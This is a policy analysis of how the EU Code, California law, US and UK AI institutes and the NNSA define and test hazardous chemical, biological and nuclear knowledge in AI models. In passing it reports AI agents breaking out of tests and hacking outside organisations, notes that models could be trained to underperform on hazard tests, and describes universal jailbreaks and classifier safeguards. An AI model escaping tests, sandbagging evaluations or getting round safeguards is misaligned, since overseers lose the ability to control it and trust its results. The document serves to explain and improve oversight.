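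Economists use "barriers to entry" for whatever keeps newcomers out of a market. For weapons, the barriers include information, money, equipment, materials and practical skill, so a model that explains a method perfectly may leave the other barriers in place. The entry does not specify how much each barrier matters. It covers the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials", so help with obtaining weapons or materials counts as well as help with the science.

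Most of the difficulty comes from the word "significantly", which the glossary does not define. To measure how much a model lowers a barrier, testers need a baseline. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of harmless stand-in tasks using a search engine and 15% using a new model. One company could report a small gain of five percentage points, while another could report that the model raised novices' success rate by 50%. If the comparison group had used last year's chatbots instead of a search engine, the gain might disappear. The entry gives neither a baseline nor a threshold, so it allows all of these readings.

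The entry also names no agent, technique, topic or type of document, so an engineer cannot check the influenza review against Appendix 1.4 the way a customs officer can check a shipment against the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The omission is reasonable because a list would have the same gaps and delays as the chemical schedules, and a public list of the most dangerous topics could help an attacker. But it also means that a virologist who reads the Code learns nothing about which of her questions a model should answer.

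### California's definition

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is more specific without listing any topics. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the law, one way a model could contribute is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

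SB 53 thus sets a numerical threshold for the harm and describes the help a model must provide, while the EU entry does neither. California's standard for the help is probably higher, because a model could lower a barrier for beginners without matching an expert's assistance. The law also excludes model output that someone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion would cover a plain summary of the influenza review, but it might not cover a synthesis of many scattered papers, which models are good at producing, because nobody has published the information in that form.

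The exclusion limits what counts as a catastrophic risk under the law, but a company can still refuse to answer users' questions about the review. Like the EU, California lets large developers write their own frameworks and set the capability thresholds in them. The figure of 50 people describes the disaster that a company should prevent, but the company still has to work out how capable a model must be before that disaster becomes a material risk.

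### What each signatory decides for itself

The Code turns its short CBRN entry into a series of steps. The company makes the substantive decision at almost every one.

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks (Measure 2.1) | CBRN is always on the list | Which further risks to add |
| Write scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Each risk needs scenarios | Who the attacker is and what the model does for them |
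| Set risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities | Where each tier begins and which risk is acceptable |
| Choose safeguards (Measure 5.1) | Safeguards must be appropriate and hard to get around | Which safeguards to use and what material they cover |

Measure 2.1 does not let a signatory drop the CBRN category, because CBRN is one of four specified risks that the drafters have already classified as systemic. For most other dangers, such as risks to critical infrastructure, the signatory analyses whether the risk is systemic.

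The scenarios under Measure 2.2 need only be "appropriate" in number and detail. The company's testers must work at least as skilfully as the attackers in these scenarios, so a company that imagines a lone beginner will probably test its model less hard than one that imagines a small team of trained biologists, and may conclude that the same model is safer.

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define tiers for each specified risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must add a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it is. These requirements constrain how a company justifies its decisions, but the Code contains no tiers of its own. Two signatories could therefore set their highest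 CBRN tier at quite different levels, and both would comply if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

In some cases, the standard for a new model is one that a company had already decided to release. A company can skip some of the work, including outside testing, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

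Measure 5.1 then lists examples of safeguards, including refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and access for vetted users only. It also lists data filtering as an example, without requiring it, and illustrates it with data that might teach a model to misreport its own reasoning. The measure does not require companies to remove biology papers from their training data. A signatory could filter out every document with two blocked terms, as the strictest rule in *Deep Ignorance* did, or train on everything and rely on refusals.

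The chapter's sixth recital encourages methods that reduce danger while keeping useful abilities, which such filters might destroy. It gives the example of "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and acknowledges that this precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods. As a recital, though, it imposes no obligation. Signatories must test whether their safeguards stop attackers, but no measure requires them to count how many ordinary medical questions their models refuse. A company could be fined for restricting too little but faces no comparable penalty for restricting too much.

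The Code comes closest to individual items in its reporting rules. Before or shortly after releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that includes the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions. The AI Office can therefore compare several companies' lists, while outside researchers can only guess at them by sending models hundreds of questions. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Companies may also withhold details from the AI Office if national security law requires it. This could well apply to a nuclear filter built on secret American information, and the AI Office would then be supervising a safeguard it could not fully inspect.

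### Who wrote the chapter and who signed it

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draw up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). These experts, rather than the European Parliament or the Commission's staff, wrote the CBRN entry. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired a group working on safety. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups. Three of them, on risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance, produced what became the Safety and Security chapter.

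The drafting took nine months and several rounds. AI companies, civil society groups and outside specialists commented on the drafts, and companies also lobbied over them. The chairs and vice-chairs later wrote that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, and to make emergency changes in rare cases. The Code was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, then confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. Elected governments therefore had a say in whether the category the experts had worded was good enough.

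*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page about the Code, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Fewer than 21 companies assess CBRN risks under the Code, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that other providers may choose to sign it. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and this is one place where companies' thresholds could become more similar.

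Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission is likely to judge those means against the Code, so the CBRN category may also apply to companies that never agreed to it.

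### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission's notice of the change, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), puts CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause.

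*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, lets it test a model by asking for the same access as the company's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the company appears to have broken the Act.

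In principle, these powers extend to the tiers that companies define within the category. The AI Office could conclude that a company's biological tier was too lax and require stronger safeguards, which would amount to an official ruling on how much help is too much. However, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the European Commission's first tool of choice. The Commission has held these talks since August 2025 and expects to intensify them. Outsiders may never learn whether officials have used them to persuade a company to lower a CBRN threshold.

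Public enforcement has so far concerned the behaviour of AI agents rather than hazardous knowledge. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that by 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings might follow within weeks. They could clarify how far the Act covers a company's internal research, but they are unlikely to settle when a model "significantly" lowers a barrier to building weapons.

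The AI Office may also have too few staff to challenge companies on this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Code's lead drafters had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, but challenging a company's biological tier requires knowledge of both the biology and how to test a model.

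### The AI Office's own thresholds and tests

In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help with assessing systemic risks, divided into six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). One lot is for CBRN. Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the contractors would hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". The Code leaves each signatory to write its own risk model, scenarios and thresholds.

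The contractors must also develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", adapt existing public tests, and draw up a standard procedure and template for reporting results. When the AI Office needs more, they can carry out uplift studies or try to break a model's safeguards. They also regularly brief the Commission on new models and methods.

A consortium led by the American non-profit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), which FAR.AI's staff published on 2 February, gives the term as three years. The partners are SecureBio, whose 542 biology questions showed how much models differ in their refusals, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, is a subcontractor for threat modelling, alongside Nemesys Insights and Equistamp.

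SecureBio (2026) planned to fit tests that existed before the contract into the Commission's framework, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves practical laboratory problems. It would also write new tests for threats that the existing ones miss, and have human experts take tests so that the Commission could compare a model's score with theirs. The Commission could therefore base a public threshold for virology on questions that a private organisation chose.

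Both announcements describe work the partners planned to do and contain no finished thresholds. Outsiders may find it hard to see later results, because the tender keeps the new tools private. Secrecy is useful because companies that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them without making it any less dangerous. But it also means that a company could satisfy its own published tier, fail a test it had never seen, and learn how the Commission had set the threshold only when it received preliminary findings. It would then have at least 21 days to respond.

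Even with a complete set of official tests, an engineer would not know what to filter. A high score on laboratory virology shows that a model may need stronger safeguards, but not which documents gave it that ability or which questions it should refuse. The tests are also immature. Vanschoren's study found that safety benchmarks were still under active development, while those for general ability were fairly mature.

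For now, companies mostly use their own methods. In October 2026 GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concluded that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. Their results are difficult to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. Most of their evaluations cover a model's ordinary public release, and they consider programmes that give trusted users more access less consistently. The AI Office also has limited information about how companies respond to worrying findings. GovAI knows the subject well as a subcontractor on the CBRN lot, but it also works for the office whose supervision it wants to strengthen.

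GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. Two of these areas bear directly on the threshold: companies should report biological uplift in a standard format, and they should name the safeguard that applies when a model crosses each capability threshold. The other three are evaluating the risks of trusted access, setting up monitoring and incident reporting after release, and reporting how well safeguards withstand misuse. Reporting on safeguards also requires an agreed test. An earlier GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026), found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

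GovAI was still asking for a standard format more than eight months after FAR.AI announced the contract, which suggests that the template in the tender was not yet in general use. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Signatories could adopt the others now, because they only describe ways to meet the Code's general requirements. None of the five priority areas expressly covers refusals of legitimate questions, so a company could follow all of them without telling the AI Office how often its model refuses a virologist's questions about the influenza review.

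## How government institutes' tests and guidance define hazardous chemistry and biology

The AI institutes in Britain and the United States influence the definition of hazardous chemistry and biology mainly by testing models and advising developers on how to test them. Designing a test involves choosing the tasks, deciding what to compare the model with, and setting the score that counts as worrying. Those choices determine much of what "dangerous capability" means.

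### Tasks, comparisons and pass marks

Two trials with novices reached very different results, probably in large part because they used different tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. The completion rate for the workflow was 5.2% with models and 6.6% without. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with models and five without completed it, so the trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect on completion.

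*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Four of the tests also had scores from experts who had used the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

An official who relied on the laboratory trial might see no need for new restrictions, while one who relied on the computer tasks might want them at once. Both views are defensible because an attacker would probably need to plan the work and carry it out by hand. Neither trial covers the much stronger models of late 2026.

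The choice of comparison group, which the EU Code leaves open, can also determine the result. The developer of a model called Beam tested its biological knowledge, its refusals and its effect on human participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Open-weight models are ones anyone can download and run. By contrast, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "material uplift" as the increase in an attacker's capability over what other publicly available research or tools allow, such as internet search, open literature and community forums. These examples do not include free AI models, although a downloadable model is also a publicly available tool.

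There is a good argument for Beam's comparison. If an attacker can get an answer from a free model, withholding it elsewhere inconveniences legitimate users and protects hardly anyone. But the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by three percentage points over the best free model, and its developer then lets anyone download it. After five such releases, the rate has risen by 15 points, although every developer could truthfully report a small effect.

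Testers also have to decide how good a model's instructions must be to count as hazardous. Under the threshold exceedance framework, instructions are expert-level if they are as accurate, clear and deep as those of an educator with a PhD. That is one possible reading of "expert-level assistance" in California's law, though a court might choose another.

Pass marks also go out of date, because once every leading model passes a test, a threshold based on it cannot separate a dangerous model from a safe one. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed biology tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. They found that many of the tasks no longer gave useful information about AI models, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult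 tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk.

The UK AI Security Institute found that AI agents' measured capability changed when it raised the usual cap on how much computing power they could use. A developer testing under a low cap could therefore report in good faith that a model falls below a threshold, while a government tester using a higher cap finds that the same model exceeds it.

### From a score to a restriction

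A worrying test score does not by itself show that a developer should remove anything from a model. Beam's developer measured chemical knowledge with WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used for biology. The models it compared answered between 58.6% and 78.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the test does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation. A model that scored 78% could refuse dangerous requests that a model scoring 60% would answer.

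The developer still has to choose which kind of knowledge restriction to use, if any, and the right choice depends partly on how people will use the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's output filter, so the developer has a stronger reason to keep the knowledge out of the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the filter in place, and may prefer to leave the knowledge in for scientists. A developer could therefore reasonably respond to the same score with data filtering for one model and an output filter for another.

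Developers must also weigh the loss of useful abilities, which a hazard test does not measure. To decide whether removing virology papers is worthwhile, a developer needs to know how much worse the model would become at helping doctors and vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues had to run separate tests of general knowledge to find out how their strictest filter affected the model's other abilities.

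A test can become the working definition of hazardous knowledge. If a developer judges a data filter by how much it lowers a model's score on a hazard test, the filter will look successful whenever the score falls, even if it misses dangerous knowledge that the test does not cover. An institute that writes or endorses a widely used test may therefore influence what developers remove without recommending its removal.

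### The American draft guidance on chemical and biological misuse

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, published the second public draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Appendix D describes chemical and biological misuse in detail over about 16 pages. A similar appendix covers cyber attacks, but none covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

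The guidelines concern marginal risk, meaning the additional or new risk from a model. To estimate it, Appendix D suggests that a developer start by considering the possible attackers. It separates states from other actors and offers three profiles of non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer can then consider each attacker's scientific experience, time, access to materials and skill with AI models.

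The appendix then gives three broad example scenarios: the release of a known agent that could start an epidemic, the release of a known chemical or non-contagious agent in a crowded place, and the design or release of a new or enhanced agent. For each, the developer asks which barriers the model might lower. Barriers can be technical, such as a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, or operational, such as the need for equipment and money. They can also be motivational, because an attacker who thinks a weapon is too hard to make may never try. A model could lower that barrier just by making a complicated process look manageable.

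The developer then sets priorities based on how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to overcome the barriers. Under this method, a plain explanation of the influenza review would probably get low priority. A trained virologist could read the review without help, and a novice who understood it would still lack the laboratory skill. Help with the experimental methods behind it might get higher priority, since those methods are closer to a technical barrier.

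Appendix D also ranks types of evidence. Automated question sets are quick and cover many topics. Experts can examine a model's answers or question it themselves. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment as evidence of real-world capability, and laboratory work that closely matches the dangerous task the most reliable. Because such work is expensive and can itself be dangerous, the appendix describes safer substitutes, such as tasks with harmless viruses.

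Another substitute is to compare a new model with one that people already understand. If a laboratory study has found that model A gives worrying help, and model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory problems, model B's developer might conclude that its risk is manageable. This comparison saves smaller companies a lot of work, but it assumes that the questions predict laboratory performance. Elsewhere the institute warns that doing well on one task may be poor evidence about another, even when the two look related.

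The appendix is more specific about attackers, barriers and testing methods than the EU Code's CBRN entry. But it sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous, and it lets developers meet the guidelines' objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate". Under the appendix, developers can publish their general method and broad categories of attacker, but they may need to limit who sees detailed scenarios, risk estimates and information about specific pathogens. The public would therefore probably not be able to find out how a developer classed influenza, for example.

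The institute wrote that assessing these risks "requires close coordination" between developers and government, because developers understand their models and officials know more about threats. Officials might be able to give a developer profiles of likely attackers and the factors that affect whether an attack succeeds. The developer could then base its threshold on government knowledge, though outsiders would struggle to tell which parts came from officials.

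### What Johns Hopkins wanted changed, and what became of the draft

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats, welcomed the new Appendix D but asked for six changes in comments submitted in March 2025 (Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). Some would have widened the hazard the appendix describes. The center wanted more attention to accidents, since most people who use models for biology mean well and a model might give one of them a protocol with an unexpected danger. It also wanted the appendix to mention the risk of bringing back extinct pathogens and to call for tests of whether a chatbot can help people misuse specialised biological AI models.

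Hanke and colleagues also worried that the guidance could lead to more dangerous experiments, because a developer whose model had given alarming answers might feel pressure to check in a laboratory whether those answers worked. They asked NIST to recommend against close-match tests that involve making dangerous, transmissible agents. The draft had noted only that organisations typically find safe substitutes more valuable. They also asked for cybersecurity standards to protect any sensitive findings that developers share with one another.

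Hanke and colleagues' remaining request for the appendix was about safeguards. The draft recommended that developers document how a safeguard would reduce risk, but they asked how developers would know which safeguards worked. They suggested adding groups to uplift studies, with some participants using a heavily safeguarded version of a model and others a less protected one, to measure how much protection the safeguards gave. They also wanted NIST to link safeguards to levels of risk, which would have helped developers decide what to do after a bad test result.

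Beyond the appendix, they argued that the guidelines focused too much on language models. They thought the greatest danger of new pathogens came from the large AI models that biologists use to design proteins and other biological sequences, and wanted the guidelines to cover those as well. The draft deals mainly with models that answer questions and help with laboratory work.

NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-1. The draft was based partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. In December 2026, NIST's list of AI news included two later numbers in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final AI 800-1. The newer drafts cover measurement methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on standardised tests, with comments due by the end of March 2026, and the November 2026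 draft covers uplift. Better methods would make developers' results easier to compare, but a developer looking for NIST's view of which chemical and biological scenarios matter still has to use a draft from January 2025.

### The American testing agreements

The institute made its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum giving the institute access to its major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements and to work on recommendations with its British counterpart (Nextgov, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI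 and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

The centre later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, does not describe what changed in the two earlier agreements but gives some details of the testing.

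Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers measure what a model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The tested model is therefore more dangerous than the one the public uses. A high score may mean only that the company's refusal training and filters must block many dangerous answers. The score can still matter to the public if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards.

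The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can use questions that would be dangerous to publish and compare a model's answers with secret knowledge. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies, regularly provides feedback. NIST's current list of tasks for the centre includes developing evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, among others. The official view of a dangerous chemical capability may therefore combine the judgments of several agencies, and outsiders may be unable to find out which agency supplied which part.

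By May 2026, the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement gives no results and does not show how many of the evaluations concerned chemistry or biology. The centre publishes some assessments of individual models. Those that NIST has announced in 2026 include assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all from Chinese developers. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation with the British institute that focused on cyber attacks. In late 2024, the two institutes also published results from joint pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

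The developer decides how to respond to a finding. According to NIST, the agreements support information-sharing and drive "voluntary product improvements". If testers find that a model helps too much with chemistry, the company can add a filter, retrain the model, delay its release or disagree with them. Officials could informally press the company to act, and agencies could decline to buy the model. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. A test result could therefore affect the company's sales, but only those to the government.

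### DualChem

DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, is the clearest public example of the American centre helping to define a chemical hazard. It came out of a February 2025 research agreement between Scale and the centre. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), staff of the centre and other government specialists then informed the test's scope and the taxonomy behind its questions.

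Chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design, synthesis, purification and the management of information. Each is realistic and could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that a typical question might be how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could make a good or a bad material.

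The government therefore chose the category and helped organise it, while the chemists chose the questions. The published summary sets no threshold. Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. No official has announced whether 67% is too high. Judging that from these questions alone would be hard, because a high score also means that a model is good at helping honest chemists. Removing the knowledge needed to answer them would remove a good deal of ordinary laboratory chemistry.

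Scale also measured uplift and found that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. Sehwag told FedScoop that the aim was to measure how much help a novice could get, but these participants already knew much more chemistry than most people. The result may be a poor guide to how much a model would help someone with no training, who might gain more because they start out knowing less, or gain less because they cannot spot a model's mistakes.

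Models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying a risk and refusing. The researchers expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more in the opposite case, but did not find this pattern. Some of these answers may have been appropriate, since a chemistry student's question can be dual-use and still deserve an answer. But if refusals do not follow the balance of risk and benefit, an honest chemist has no good way to predict which questions a model will answer.

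The models also did poorly at rating how dual-use a question was. Scale had them score the severity of scenarios that experts had marked as benign or harmful, and the scores matched the experts' judgments only weakly. This matters for data filters as well as refusals, because some developers, including O'Brien and colleagues, have used language models to help label text. If models rate chemistry as poorly as DualChem suggests, a filter trained on their labels would discard harmless documents and keep some harmful ones.

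How bad the models' judgment is depends on how often the experts agreed with each other, but Sehwag gives no figure for this. If two chemists often disagreed on the same question, even a perfect model could not match both, and part of the gap would reflect real uncertainty about what is hazardous. If they nearly always agreed, the models' scores would look much worse. An official would need to know the rate of agreement before turning the experts' labels into a standard.

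Scale has kept the test data private. Models tend to do misleadingly well on tests they have seen before, and Fenkell told FedScoop that holding the data back was the only way to trust the results. But this means a chemist outside the project cannot review the 600 questions and object that one of them covers undergraduate material. When the American government revises its select agent list, by contrast, microbiologists can comment on each proposed change.

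Fenkell also said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That division of work is reasonable, but the centre can act on those decisions only through voluntary agreements. Unless another part of government steps in, a company whose model scores 67% can decide for itself whether to change anything.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Besides working with Anthropic and OpenAI, the British institute expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On 5 May 2026, the day of the American centre's announcement, the institute described a new partnership with Microsoft to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

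The UK AI Security Institute published early results on chemical and biological capabilities in May 2024. In December 2025 its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the institute's first public analysis of two years of testing. Most of the evaluations of individual models it has published in 2026 concern cyber attacks. Its published results therefore show how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed in a simulated attack on a computer network, but recent public evidence about how much particular models help with chemistry or biology is scarcer.

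The institute has described several ways it builds tests. In one, it puts hundreds of questions to a model and scores the answers automatically. It has also developed longer tasks for models that act as scientific assistants, which are closer to how a chemist or an attacker might use one. In November 2024 it offered payments to outside researchers who proposed new tests of dangerous capabilities. This brings in expertise the institute may lack and lets people outside government suggest what the government should treat as dangerous, although the institute decides which proposals to accept.

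The UK AI Security Institute's two most recent chemistry and biology publications, both from 26 October 2026, examine ways of restricting knowledge. One concerns data filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn from biological sequences. The institute found the filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training on new data. Filtering reduced the targeted ability without doing much damage to the rest, but someone with the right data might restore what was missing. O'Brien and colleagues had found filtering much more durable in language models, so a government that recommended it for all biological AI might be relying on a protection that fails in protein models.

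The other study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers give such tools only to approved users. If an agent can recreate a tool from the paper that describes it, this restriction protects much less than it appears to. Officials might then consider the paper hazardous too, and want to restrict its description of the method as well as the tool.

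The UK AI Security Institute also tests companies' safeguards. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, it found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", ways around a model's safeguards that work for many requests. In February 2026 it described an automated method of finding such jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reported that the institute and the American centre had both studied ChatGPT's capabilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology, and that the company's work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities.

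A company can act on this kind of finding much more easily than on a capability score. The testers can show the company the request that got through, and the company can fix the safeguard and ask them to try again. The fix makes the safeguard catch more of what the company already meant to block, and it can leave the hazard taxonomy unchanged.

Testers who attack a safeguard need to know which answers count as a breach. If they use the company's policy, they are checking how well the company enforces its own definition. If they bring their own questions, they are also applying the government's definition, and the company may learn that officials consider a topic more dangerous than it does. For example, a tester might get a model to explain the laboratory methods behind the influenza review. That is a vulnerability if the company's policy reserves those methods for verified scientists, but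 a company that allows such questions could reply that its model worked as intended.

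## The US government's list of nuclear risk indicators and the classifier built on it

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wrote a list of signs that a conversation may concern the development of a nuclear weapon and gave it to Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier for conversations with its model Claude. This is the clearest case of a public body writing part of a developer's definition of hazardous knowledge, down to the specific items. The EU Code, by contrast, names a category, and the AI institutes mostly contribute tests and descriptions of attackers. Anthropic would have struggled to write the list alone, because some of the required knowledge is restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act.

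### From red teaming to a classifier

The partnership began in April 2024 with red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model. NNSA staff tested Claude models this way for a year in a secure environment, which presumably let them draw on classified knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quoted an NNSA official who saw a "national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks.

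The NNSA then used what its testers had learned to prepare the indicators. In a technical post from August 2025, Anthropic said the list was meant to separate potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from benign ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read and use it, so it probably had to leave out, or make vaguer, any indicator that would have revealed a secret.

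Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a program that labels conversations in real time, much as a spam filter labels emails. A word like "enrichment" appears in news reports and reactor textbooks as well as in discussions of weapons, so counting suspicious words would not have worked well. Anthropic did not publish how it converted the indicators into a classifier, so outsiders don't know how closely the program follows the list.

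Next, the two sides had to check the classifier, but the NNSA could not disclose classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

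By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring what Anthropic called "a percentage" of Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

### The test on artificial prompts

In the published test, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it labelled benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the missed 5.2% of concerning prompts as harmless conversations that the tool had labelled harmful. Axios later corrected the story.

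Anthropic did not give the number of benign prompts, but its percentages allow an estimate. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of all prompts were concerning (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300, that would be about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign prompts in the long run would still make no mistakes on a set of 80 about one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard the test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate that high. Even if half of the 300 prompts had been benign, the upper limit would have been about 2%. The miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

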